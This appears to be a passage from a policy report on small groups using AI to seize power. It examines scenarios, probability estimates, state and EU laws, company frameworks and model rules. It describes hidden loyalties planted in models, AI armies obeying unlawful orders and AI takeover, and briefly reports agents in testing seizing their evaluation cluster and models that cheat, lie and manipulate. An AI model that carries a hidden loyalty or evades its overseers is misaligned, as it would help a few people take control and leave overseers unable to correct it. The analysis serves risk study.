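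They also estimated how much work such systems could do. If AI could do as much with a given amount of computation as the human brain does, a company might be able to run between 1 and 10 billion copies by 2030. A copy that never rests works 8,760 hours a year, about five times as many as a full-time employee, so the copies would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. The result depends almost entirely on the assumption about efficiency, and the copies would still need robots for physical work such as guarding a building.

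The report first discusses the risk of an AI workforce loyal to whoever runs the institution, and gives short hypothetical cases for a government, an army and an AI developer.

In the government case, a popular president announces that AI systems will take over work throughout the executive branch. The president wants them to put presidential directives first and check only minimally whether orders are legal. Journalists protest and some officials resign, but the courts, under pressure, allow the plan. By then, the officials most likely to refuse a later order have resigned or lost their jobs to the new systems.

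In the military scenario, a growing threat from a rival power leads defence officials to rush to replace soldiers with robots. The head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief. Their designers train them to follow both the law and the head of state but do not settle which comes first, so in some situations the robots would carry out an illegal order. If the robots answered to a general, he could exploit the same flaw by ordering them to start a coup, whereas today he would have to persuade his soldiers to join one.

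In the company case, a leading developer replaces its senior engineers with an AI system trained to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers also want it to have ethical limits, but managers successfully argue that these would harm productivity. The chief executive now has a workforce that will do unethical things as long as they are legal, including some that could make a coup possible later.

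These stories are offered only as illustrations and are not evidence of how often such things would happen. They are useful because nobody in them has to be plotting a coup at the start. Each decision has an ordinary motive, such as efficiency, fear of an enemy or a leader's wish to see his instructions carried out.

As a remedy, Forethought recommends making every AI system obey the law above any leader, but expects this to be hard to specify. In a constitutional crisis, for example, different authorities disagree about what the law is, and an AI system may lack the context to judge. People may also be reluctant to let a military robot decide which orders are lawful. Davidson told AXRP that under current American law it might be completely legal to program robots to follow the commander-in-chief's instructions.

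The report also considers AI systems with hidden loyalties, which appear to serve the institution that uses them but would side with someone else at a decisive moment. Forethought thinks the beneficiary would most likely be an executive at a leading developer, but could also be an official, a senior employee or a foreign government. In April 2025 it judged that secretly giving a prominent AI system such a loyalty would be very difficult, but it worries that this may get easier as AI takes over AI research and fewer people monitor the work. Auditors will also get better tools, and Forethought does not claim to know whether they will gain more than the people trying to plant hidden loyalties.

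Davidson suggested in the interview that it might be enough for 10 per cent of an AI army to have the hidden loyalty, if the other 90 per cent were designed to do nothing in a confused constitutional crisis. This is Singh's theory applied to machines, except that human commanders stay out of a coup because they are afraid or uncertain, while the machines would stay out because their designer thought inaction was the safe choice.

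### Exclusive access

The report's remaining concern is that a few people might gain exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons design. This risk does not depend on the army using robots or ministries using AI. According to the report, if everybody had such AI, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because others could resist with the same tools.

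Access to advanced AI will probably narrow to fewer developers, and to fewer people within each one. Rising costs leave fewer firms able to compete, and the first company to automate AI research may pull ahead of the others. Governments may also merge the remaining projects into one, partly to keep powerful systems away from terrorists and rival states.

In 2025, AI company employees could use models with few safeguards some months before the public got more restricted versions. As models become more dangerous, companies will probably stop giving most of their staff full access. But a chief executive could demand an exemption from these limits by citing productivity, and a head of state could do so by citing national security.

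This argument supports the side-effect charge and is more careful than Howard's. A precaution against bottom-up misuse can leave a few people with much stronger AI than anyone who might oppose them. But such precautions are only one of several causes of this gap in the report, alongside higher costs and faster research.

In the report's longest story, the American government puts all frontier AI development into one project in 2030 to protect national security. The project's fictional head, Nathan Reeves, replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. At first he wants to keep control of his work because he fears the Pentagon will turn it into a weapon, not because he wants to become a dictator. By the end, combat robots that secretly obey him have surrounded the White House, and the generals cannot call them off.

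This scenario is among the more demanding because it requires both an automated army and a single dominant project. Exclusive access could also help with older kinds of coup. A president trying to weaken the courts could ask for political strategy, propaganda and a list of gaps in the constitution, and deny opponents the same help. This seems the most plausible of the report's routes in the near term, because it requires the least new technology and executive coups already happen. AI also makes the smallest difference here, since a president still has to win votes, survive protests and rely on human police.

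### Whether a company could overpower a state

Company leaders start from a weaker position than a president because they have neither an army nor a claim to govern. In *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who writes about the future of AI, explains how they might still become dangerous. She begins by arguing that people will increasingly need AI to find software flaws, detect fraud and protect themselves from drones controlled by other people's AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars.

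In June 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were within a few months of each other, and customers could fairly easily replace one company's model with another's. Cotra argues that this could change once AI speeds up AI research. If AI made research ten times as fast, a three-month lead would amount to 30 months of progress at the old pace. The leader's systems may then be so much better that nobody else's AI can defend against them. Cotra writes, "We might be forced to rely entirely on *Claude* to protect ourselves from Claude."

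The company could then gain power in two ways. It could sell its AI to the police and the army, which would then depend on systems that might put the company's orders above the government's. Or it could keep its best AI for internal use and develop weapons that threaten the American military. Cotra says this depends heavily on how quickly AI improves, and treats the weapons scenario as plausible rather than likely. The speed-up also has to reach the leader well before its rivals, because its lead grows much less if everyone's research becomes ten times as fast within a few weeks.

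States start with far more resources than companies. According to *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, no company earns even 1 per cent of the world's income. A government can also arrest a company's executives, cut off its electricity or take it over. One reader of Cotra's essay replied that partial or full nationalisation was much more likely than a company overpowering the state, with the president's administration deciding which goals the models are trained to pursue and when companies may release them.

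Leicht's *Locked Down* gives historical support for this reply. States have kept their monopoly on violence by absorbing powerful technologies, from tanks and missiles to supercomputers, and Leicht expects them to do the same with AI. But he warns that blind trust in the process would lead towards "dangerous and self-entrenching power concentration", since a government that stops an ambitious company may keep the power it takes from it. In a CBS interview quoted in Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Amodei also said that a single government could abuse the technology "just as easily as a single company could". He preferred joint oversight by several democracies, although the head of a company has an obvious interest in keeping the technology out of any one government's hands.

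A government can stop a company only if it notices the danger in time. When Forethought published its report, no rule required developers to publicly disclose the capabilities of models they used internally. In Cotra's scenario, the decisive gap opens within months, possibly inside one company. Her argument is therefore stronger if officials learn about new models only when the public does than if they can see inside the leading developers.

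### What the 23 per cent means

nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, tried to put numbers on these dangers. The essay appeared in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026, and "nonplus" is the author's name on the forum LessWrong. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 per cent. This assumes that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives this century and that someone solves the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

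Heads of government account for most of this risk. An autocracy could pull ahead of democratic countries in AI, or an elected leader could join forces with a top AI company, and nonplus gives these two routes the highest chances. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8 per cent, roughly a third of the total. The main reason nonplus gives for this smaller share is that its own government can notice the company's growing power and is strong enough to intervene.

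The 23 per cent is not the chance of an AI-enabled coup, because a dictator whose country wins the AI race already holds power at home. The total also leaves out everyone who expects to fall short of the threshold, such as a ruling party of a few thousand people.

The author produced the figures by combining gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs were more detailed gut estimates. Breaking a guess into parts can expose a contradiction or an overlooked step, but it doesn't add observations. Nobody has seen superintelligence, so there are no cases from which to count how often a small group took control. The ranges around the figures are wide, as nonplus acknowledges.

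Small differences in judgement can greatly change an estimate that multiplies the chances of several steps. Suppose a route to power has four steps, and an author gives each a 50 per cent chance once the previous one has happened. The whole route then has a chance of 0.5^4, or about 6 per cent, but at 70 per cent for each step it has a chance of about 24 per cent. Two reasonable people could easily differ by 20 percentage points on, say, whether a cabinet would resist.

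The 23 per cent estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that alignment is solved. Someone who thinks the first has an 80 per cent chance, and the second a 50 per cent chance if the first happens, would put the chance of both at 40 per cent. Multiplying this by 23 per cent gives about a 9 per cent chance that both conditions hold and fewer than 25 people take over. Takeovers in worlds where either condition fails would need a separate estimate.

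Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two self-described sceptics of catastrophe claims, asks readers to examine the assumptions and mathematics behind such seemingly precise figures. That is good advice, but it does not show that the true risk is lower, because a poorly supported estimate can be too low as well as too high.

The division of the total is more useful than the total because it rests on the disputable claim that governments will notice and stop an ambitious company. Readers who find Cotra's scenario convincing should raise the 8 per cent, while those who agree with Leicht that states absorb dangerous technologies should lower it and perhaps raise the share for heads of government.

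### Grounds for doubt

A general would hesitate to replace soldiers with AI in a coup if the AI might disobey, and the AI of 2026 often disobeyed. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher and member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, warned in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) that current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. One of his examples is the July 2026 attack on the software company Hugging Face, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the cluster of computers running their evaluation.

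Forethought had anticipated this objection. If an AI system is obviously unreliable, people are less likely to attempt a coup with it. If its faults are hidden, they may go ahead, succeed, and then lose power to the AI. The public loses control either way, so the objection is reassuring only while the faults are visible. It also does not lower the 23 per cent figure, which is already conditional on the systems obeying.

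Developers could help prevent someone from using a model to seize power by training it to refuse plainly unconstitutional orders. But that person may be among those who decide how to train it, so somebody independent has to check the training.

Another reason for doubt is that replacing soldiers, tax inspectors and power-station engineers would take years of purchasing, testing and repairs, and the army would probably be among the more cautious customers. Sceptics in Breakthrough Journal argue more generally that technologies spread through the real world, not through "the frictionless environments of spreadsheets". Forethought replies that war or the threat of war could rush deployment, and that a coup needs only a fraction of the armed forces. Historically, a few battalions have been enough when they could keep the others from intervening.

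This reply works for the seizure itself but less well for the years afterwards. A ruler with a few automated battalions and an unautomated economy would still need the rest of the country to cooperate, as the officers in Ghana did. Slow diffusion would make an AI-enabled coup much easier to reverse, unless the ruler stayed in power long enough to finish the automation.

Slow adoption would also give rivals and institutions time to respond. Davidson thinks mature democracies are robust against military coups and that American military personnel are strongly opposed to breaking the law. Executive coups usually involve a long struggle with the courts, opposition parties and the press. In a 2026 ECPS interview, *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Davidson warned that democratic institutions may struggle to govern innovation at machine speed.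 Even the quick court order in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon took weeks, which could be a long time in Cotra's scenario. But institutions may still notice that a president is ignoring judges, even if they cannot follow every advance in AI.

Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of its proposed protections on the way to a coup, but replies that some would take more than one person to remove, and that a leader who sees no clear opportunity may never consider seizing power. It also hopes that powerful people will support the protections in advance, since none of them knows who would end up in control. That hope is probably too optimistic about a president or chief executive who already expects to end up in control.

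Many researchers think takeover by AI itself is the greater danger. Christiano puts its chance at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He also estimates a 1 in 3 chance that, without a slowdown, someone could have superintelligence able to overthrow a government within a year, according to Zvi (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Dean Ball, by contrast, considers the concentration of power the largest and most serious kind of long-term risk.

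Christiano's and nonplus's figures are compatible, because Christiano's are for people losing control to AI and nonplus's apply only if people keep it. If someone accepts a 50 per cent chance of AI takeover and treats alignment as solved in the remaining cases, nonplus's 23 per cent applies to that half and adds about 12 percentage points. Both sets of numbers are judgements, so the calculation shows only that a person can take both dangers seriously.

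Takeovers by AI and takeovers by people using AI also share some of the same steps. AI that can overthrow a government on its own could presumably help a person do it. Hadshar's *New 80k problem profile*, a post about the guide she wrote for 80,000 Hours, mentions the complaint that most takeovers would involve both people and AI systems seeking power, and that the two kinds would be hard to tell apart at the time.

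Measures to stop a small group from seizing power can conflict with measures to keep AI under control. Cotra notes that keeping several companies at the same level would prevent one from dominating, but would also intensify the race and leave each company less time to make its AI controllable. Someone mainly worried about rogue AI may want a single careful project, which Forethought considers the most dangerous arrangement if a person wants to seize power.

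*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary people could lose their influence without anyone seizing power. In its account, economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well because they needed people to take part. As machines become better at most of the work people do, firms and governments that keep humans involved will lose out to those that don't. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits also has less reason to look after its citizens.

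In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar discussed a version of this in which people do benefit. Elections continue, voters choose whoever offers the best material rewards, and everybody gets richer. Meanwhile, a handful of oligarchs decide on foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe. Rules against coups would not prevent this outcome, because nobody breaks the law. Power would still be concentrated, which suggests that an account of the danger based only on dramatic seizures is too narrow.

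### Compared with the non-state attacker

Both threats involve people using AI to do harm they could not otherwise do, but they differ in almost every other way that matters for policy.

| | Non-state attacker | Small group seizing power |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Anyone with the motive and access to a capable model; possibly many people | A head of government, senior officer or company leader; very few people |
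| Capability needed | Expert help with a missing step, such as making a pathogen | AI that replaces many supporters, or that is far better than opponents' AI |
| Effect of wider access to the same AI | More potential attackers, though also more defenders | A smaller advantage from exclusive access; little effect on an army already loyal to one person |
| Reversibility | Deaths are permanent, but institutions usually survive to respond | Reversible while rulers need people; possibly permanent if AI replaces them |
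| Safeguards that bind | Filters, identity checks, protection of model weights, controls on materials, police | Courts and legislatures, rules that bind executives, models that refuse unlawful orders, independent rivals |

The difference in capability supports the 2023 drafters' ranking of the dangers, but that argument weakens as AI improves. If Christiano's forecast is even roughly right, the two dangers may arrive only a short time apart.

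The two threats differ in the kind of capability they involve as well as the amount. Instructions for making a pathogen are just as dangerous when many other people have them. Exclusive access to an AI that excels at strategy helps a usurper because opponents lack it. Wider access to the same model therefore tends to increase the danger from attackers and reduce the advantage of the few who already had it. This is the main reason one rule about access may not suit both threats. But wider access reduces only the advantages that come from being ahead. Giving the public better chatbots will do little to stop a president who commands an army of obedient robots.

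A seizure of power could be harder to reverse than an attack, which is a reason to take it seriously even if it is less likely. An attack can kill millions, but there would normally still be scientists, courts and voters to work out what went wrong. Past dictatorships fell partly because soldiers changed sides or workers stopped cooperating. Forethought fears that a ruler with enough AI could replace even the allies who helped with the coup, and then use AI systems to pursue the same goals indefinitely. A pandemic that ended civilisation would be at least as permanent, so the comparison depends on how bad a realistic worst case is for each.

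Safeguards against an attacker work because other people operate them. A company can refuse his request, a laboratory supplier can check his name, and the threat of prison may deter him unless he is willing to die. But someone trying to seize power may run the company or expect to control the police. Protecting model weights helps against both threats, but only if the protection also binds the most senior people. For example, the two-person approval rule that Shevlane and colleagues suggested in 2023 would not stop a chief executive who had given both approval roles to AI systems that obey him.

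## Whether later laws and company rules cover the seizure of power

A chief executive can overrule a company's internal safeguards, so any real limit on the chief executive has to come from someone else. In 2025, lawmakers in California and New York and officials in Brussels finished rules for frontier AI developers. Each set of rules defines the risk that developers must manage, and that definition largely determines whether the rules cover a seizure of power.

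### Fifty casualties or a billion dollars

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and signed its successor, SB 53, in September 2025. An analysis for a committee of the California State Assembly described SB 53 as much narrower than the vetoed bill, with a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. The law does not ban any models, but it requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it.

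The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a database of AI laws. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must also do at least one of three things:

1. give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
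2. carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
3. escape the control of its developer or user.

These are close to the three examples in President Biden's order of 2023, so the emphasis of that year survived into law.

Suppose the head of an AI company uses an unreleased model to find gaps in the constitution, write propaganda and blackmail legislators, and gains control of the government without violence. The risk of this is not catastrophic as SB 53 defines the term, because nobody dies and no property is damaged. The law does not count a fall in the value of shares as property damage.

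Even if soldiers do shoot people, the second half of the definition is still an obstacle. The model has not helped with any of the listed weapons, and the other conditions are harder to meet the more control a usurper has over the model. It has not escaped anyone's control, because it did what the chief executive asked. The blackmail would count as extortion, but the chief executive supervised it.

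A hidden loyalty fits the definition better. If an insider trains a model to serve an army until a decisive moment and then obey him, the model escapes its user's control at that moment, and the definition applies if more than 50 people die. It might also apply to autonomous weapons that kill without supervision. Insiders are therefore not exempt, but most of the ways they might take power are not among the harms California listed.

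SB 53 covers seizures of power by officials less fully. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government". A coup is unlawful, so the exclusion should not cover one, but the law's duties fall on the developer, which would have to foresee that an official was going to break the law. The exclusion does cover lawful ways of entrenching a government, such as using purchased data to track opposition organisers. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal body's contract with a developer, and a secrecy clause in a defence contract could create such a conflict.

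New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's client alert. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, from another firm, Morrison Foerster, notes that the two states now use the same definition of catastrophic risk. The cases above therefore have the same result under both states' laws.

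The text of the amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), defines a "person" as an individual, a company or another nongovernmental body. A government agency that trained its own frontier model would therefore not be a developer under the Act. The Act would not cover a single national project like the one in Forethought's story about 2030, unless a private contractor did the training.

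The legislators could defend their choice on the grounds that a state has little authority over the federal government, and that a developer can plan for a threshold of 50 casualties more easily than for a vague duty to protect democracy. It is a weaker defense that criminal law already forbids insurrection and blackmail, because it also forbids murder and biological weapons, and both states still wanted developers to look for those dangers in advance.

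### What the states learn about internal use

Forethought complained in April 2025 that developers did not have to tell the public what their internal models could do. They still don't have to in these two states, where a developer must publish a report on a new model only when it makes the model available to third parties.

The main duties in both laws apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Such a developer must explain how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, and review its safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company. It must also send a state office a summary of any assessment of that risk, so state officials will learn more than the public. The summaries are normally due every three months. A developer can set another reasonable schedule on its own in California, but needs the office's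 agreement in New York.

These summaries partly address Cotra's worry that one company could pull far ahead before anyone outside noticed. If a company gained a decisive lead within six months, officials might receive two summaries in that time. But the company writes the summaries, and they have to cover only catastrophic risk as the law defines it. A company could truthfully report a low risk of mass casualties while building a lead that its chief executive intended to use against the government.

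California also protects employees who assess or manage safety risks if they report a danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. Large developers must offer them an anonymous internal channel and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those accused in a report. The legislators evidently considered that a leader might be the wrongdoer. But the special protection applies only to catastrophic risks and breaches of the law, so a researcher who discovered plans for a bloodless takeover might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. RAISE has no whistleblower rules.

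New York, on the other hand, requires large developers to disclose their owners in a statement filed with a new state office before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. A privately held company has to name everyone who owns at least 5 per cent of it, but a listed company only has to name owners of 50 per cent or more. Few listed companies have such an owner, and a founder whose shares carry extra votes can control a listed company with a much smaller stake. This requirement is closer to registration than to the licensing that Howard opposed, because the Act does not set out grounds for refusing a company that files and pays its share of the office's costs.

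California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. New York can fine a company up to $3 million for a repeated violation. Such fines would not deter anyone with a serious chance of taking over a country. The laws are more likely to help by warning officials early.

### The broader European definition

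The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) describes one way to comply. The chairs of the drafting group called the Code voluntary, but a company that does not sign it must still meet the Act's requirements.

The Act defines a systemic risk as one that arises specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the European market, either because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". It must also be one that can be "propagated at scale across the value chain", meaning from the developer through the companies that build on its model to their customers.

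This definition does not require a minimum number of deaths. A bloodless takeover would harm fundamental rights and society as a whole, and the EU AI Act's *Recital 110 Systemic risks of general-purpose AI models* mentions harm to democratic processes.

A hidden loyalty in a model that ministries buy would spread along the value chain. It is less clear that a chief executive's use of a model inside his own company would do so, because it may never involve a customer. The Code defines "use" to include the developer's own use, which supports a broad reading but does not settle the question.

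Even on a broad reading, the duty to consider a takeover is weak. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must then look for other systemic risks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, included concentration of power among the examples to review in a sample framework based on the Code (METR, 2025). A conscientious developer would therefore consider it, but another might decide that the risk was too remote to include, which would be much harder to argue about biological weapons.

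The Code goes further on insiders than the 2023 proposals did, and its first example of an insider threat is senior management. But it then refers to "other disgruntled employees", which suggests a manager who turns against the company, and the definition concerns hostile operations. A chief executive who has the board's support fits that description less easily. The Code describes outside attackers much more precisely, as a group comparable to about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation.

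Developers must also report serious incidents that involve their models. They have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. If a takeover killed nobody and did not disrupt critical infrastructure, the fifteen-day limit would probably apply. Military coups usually succeed or fail well before then. The company required to report the takeover might also be the one responsible for it.

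The table applies the definitions to four cases. The answers are interpretations, since no court has ruled on facts like these.

| Case | California and New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| A terrorist gets help from a model with a pathogen that could kill thousands | Covered | Covered, and always assessed |
| A chief executive uses an internal model for a bloodless takeover | Not covered | Arguably covered, if the developer identifies the risk |
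| An insider plants a hidden loyalty in a model that an army uses, and more than 50 people die | Probably covered | Arguably covered, but not if the system is exclusively for military use |
| A government lawfully uses a model to track its opponents | Excluded for the US federal government | Arguably a risk to fundamental rights, but with an exemption for exclusive national security use |

### What the companies test for

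Company frameworks could cover more than the law requires. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) listed the frameworks in force that November, including OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September. The institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, covered eight developers but listed no framework for three of them, the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, which make many of the best open models.

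*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) compares OpenAI's framework with a list of 24 risk categories that MIT researchers compiled from earlier studies. OpenAI prioritised testing for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Power centralisation was among the 21 categories it did not prioritise. OpenAI could study it, but the framework did not require it to.

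OpenAI's 2025 framework no longer tracked persuasion, the category in its 2023 framework that came closest to the seizure of power. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through other policies.

OpenAI chose its priorities by asking whether a danger was plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. A permanent dictatorship would meet the last test better than most cyberattacks do. But OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, so a takeover without many casualties may not qualify, as under California's law. A takeover would also be hard to measure, for the reasons Shevlane and colleagues gave in 2023.

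The chief executive, or someone he designates, also decides how the framework operates. He appoints the internal Safety Advisory Group, provides its resources and can reject its recommendations. He can also decide without it, because OpenAI wrote that the group cannot "filibuster". A committee of the board oversees these decisions. Coggins and colleagues state that the chief executive helps lead that committee, but Sam Altman had left it in September 2024, so this check is stronger than they suggest. They are right that a framework that gives one person so much discretion cannot do much to constrain him.

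They also describe the framework as "materially nothing more than a PDF file". That was fair in 2025, but since January 2026 a large developer that breaks its own published framework can face a penalty in California. If a company wrote limits on its leaders into its framework, the attorney general might be able to enforce them, although the law defines such frameworks as plans for managing catastrophic risk. The risk of penalties also gives companies a reason not to add promises the law doesn't require.

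Anthropic's policy of May 2025 focused on weapons and on AI that could automate AI research. It also excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its security measures for powerful models had to withstand. Anthropic comprehensively rewrote the policy in February 2026. Google DeepMind's framework covered weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research and models that might undermine human control.

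The tests for automating AI research are relevant because a model with this ability could give one developer the lead that Cotra fears. The companies treated the ability mainly as a reason to guard the model and keep it under control, and did not ask what their own leaders might do with the lead. In an April 2025 paper on technical safety, Google DeepMind named stable dictatorship among the societal risks it left out of scope. The company had at least considered the danger, which the paper's engineering methods could not have solved.

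### Models that refuse

Developers have done the most to address the seizure of power in their rules for how models should behave. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which describes the character and conduct the company tries to train into the model. One of its few absolute rules forbids Claude to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the armed forces or the economy, even if Anthropic makes the request.

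Anthropic's reasoning closely resembles Forethought's argument about coups and human cooperation. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power, as some soldiers and officials would have done. To judge whether a use of power is legitimate, Claude is supposed to consider whether the process is fair, whether courts, elections or a free press can hold the person using it to account, and whether that person acts openly.

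This covers a bloodless takeover, which California's definition does not cover. It also names the developer as a possible offender more directly than any of the 2023 company documents did.

The prohibition has several gaps. The constitution covers Anthropic's mainline, generally available models, but some specialised models follow different rules, and a leader planning to seize power would prefer to use one of those or have one made. Claude is supposed to refuse to take part, but not to fight back, and Anthropic wants it to accept correction and retraining through the company's legitimate processes. There are good safety reasons for this, since a model that resists retraining because it distrusts its developer could be dangerous if its judgement is wrong. But a leader who controlled the training could first train Claude not to refuse. Anthropic says it has internal mechanisms to stop its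 official channels from training Claude in harmful ways, and these mechanisms, rather than the model, would have to restrain its leaders.

Training may also fail to produce the behaviour that Anthropic describes. A request to overthrow the government is easy to recognise, but a plot is much harder to recognise when its leader divides it into a thousand ordinary tasks, such as drafting a contract or summarising a file on a judge. A human official given one of these tasks might learn its purpose from colleagues, but each copy of a model may see only its own task.

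OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. The late 2025 version includes red lines against using its models for mass surveillance or persecution, and against manipulating people at scale or eroding their participation in civic life. These overlap with the methods of an executive coup but are worded less directly than Anthropic's prohibition on seizing power. OpenAI presents them as limits on what it will allow, so in principle they bind the company as well as the model, though OpenAI itself judges whether it has kept them and can rewrite the document at any time.

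Neither company has given an outsider the power to stop its leaders from training a more obedient model for internal use. An honest refusal by the standard model could still be useful, because a plotter would then have to involve the people who train models, and each of them could refuse or report the plot.

### How experts rank the two dangers

Drafters in 2023 may have put weapons first because they thought the seizure of power was much less likely. By late 2025, AI risk specialists saw little difference in likelihood between the two dangers.

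*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds. The survey used the same MIT list of 24 risks that Coggins and colleagues had applied to OpenAI.

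For the years 2025 to 2030, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the worldwide collapse of democracy. Except in a final question about their top concerns, experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

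| | Weapons and cyberattacks | Power centralisation |
|---|---|---|
| Average severity, from 1 to 5 | 3.49 | 3.47 |
| Chance of catastrophe if current practices continue (95% interval) | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) |
| Chance of catastrophe with pragmatic, cost-effective precautions | 12% | 11% |
| Experts who put it among their top three concerns | 26.8% | 23.5% |

Power centralisation ranked fourth out of 24 on average severity and second among top concerns. The difference between it and weapons is small compared with the uncertainty. The 2023 ranking therefore does not match what these specialists believed two years later.

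However, the categories do not match the two threats exactly. Saeri and colleagues defined power centralisation as AI-driven concentration of power and resources that leads to unfair benefits and greater inequality. A few companies growing very rich would count, so an expert could rate this risk highly while thinking a coup implausible. "Weapons and cyberattacks" includes national programmes for autonomous weapons as well as lone attackers. Some tools of a takeover are in other categories, with political strategy under dangerous capabilities and surveillance under disinformation and influence.

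The experts' probabilities are probably too high. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. If those 18 risks were independent and each had a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85 per cent. Saeri and colleagues warn against this kind of calculation because the risks overlap and are likely to be correlated. They also acknowledge that experts who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that domain experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. These biases would affect the estimates for both weapons and power, so the ranking is more informative than the percentages.

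The scale may also understate how bad a seizure of power would be. It puts permanent authoritarian rule at the same level as a million deaths, and Saeri and colleagues concede that it might belong closer to 100 million. If so, an 18 per cent chance of a power catastrophe should count for more than a 21 per cent chance of an ordinary attack, though only for the part of the 18 per cent that involves such rule.

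The experts gave most of the responsibility for managing these risks to general-purpose developers and to governments and other regulators. This is sensible for a pathogen, since developers can filter answers and governments can police laboratories, but for power centralisation it means relying on the organisations that stand to gain from it. One participant observed that the companies developing AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits, and that this would be hard to reverse with technical measures alone.

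The International AI Safety Report 2026, which more than 100 experts prepared under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also has no chapter devoted to the seizure of power. Its chapters on risk cover criminal uses of AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliable systems, loss of control, the labour market and human autonomy. Because the report's purpose is to summarise scientific evidence, it favours dangers that researchers can already test. But the 2025 edition had a section on market concentration, so the new edition gave the subject less prominence just as the Delphi panel was ranking it near the top.

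### Warnings from the United Nations

Volker Türk, the United Nations' human rights chief, has made concentrated power his main complaint about AI. In a November 2025 interview in The Business Times (*Concentration of corporate power a 'huge' concern*), he said that seven or eight technology companies had more wealth than the economies of industrialised countries. He feared that power without legal limits could lead to "an exercise of powers to subjugate others".

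In a Geneva speech reported in The Straits Times' *AI being run in a ‘mediaeval’ way*, he said that five companies owned more than 70 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. He described a technology in the hands of "a select few, with virtually no checks, no balances, no participation, and no accountability".

A company's market value is the price of all its expected future profits, while the size of an economy usually means one year's output, so being worth more than a country's annual output does not make a company richer than the country. The figure for computing capacity is more relevant to the seizure of power, because whoever owns the machines decides how many copies of a model can run. But five rival owners are less dangerous than one, and their governments can still tax them or arrest their executives.

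In 2026, developers had to report incidents in California and assess systemic risks in Europe, so Türk's claim that there are virtually no checks did not hold. But none of these rules limits how much computing capacity a company may own or how its leaders may use it, so he was closer to the truth about the kind of power he had in mind. His office cannot impose such a limit. He said he had written to the leading AI companies urging them to adopt effective safeguards, but they were free to ignore the request.

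SB 53 includes a plan to spread computing power more widely. It sets up a group of 14 unpaid members to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research, preferably housed at the University of California. That part of the law takes effect only once the legislature funds it.

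## Who decided access to restricted models in 2026

The side-effect charge had its first large test in 2026, when a developer withheld its best model from the public for security reasons. Within three months, the US government was helping to decide who could use such models.

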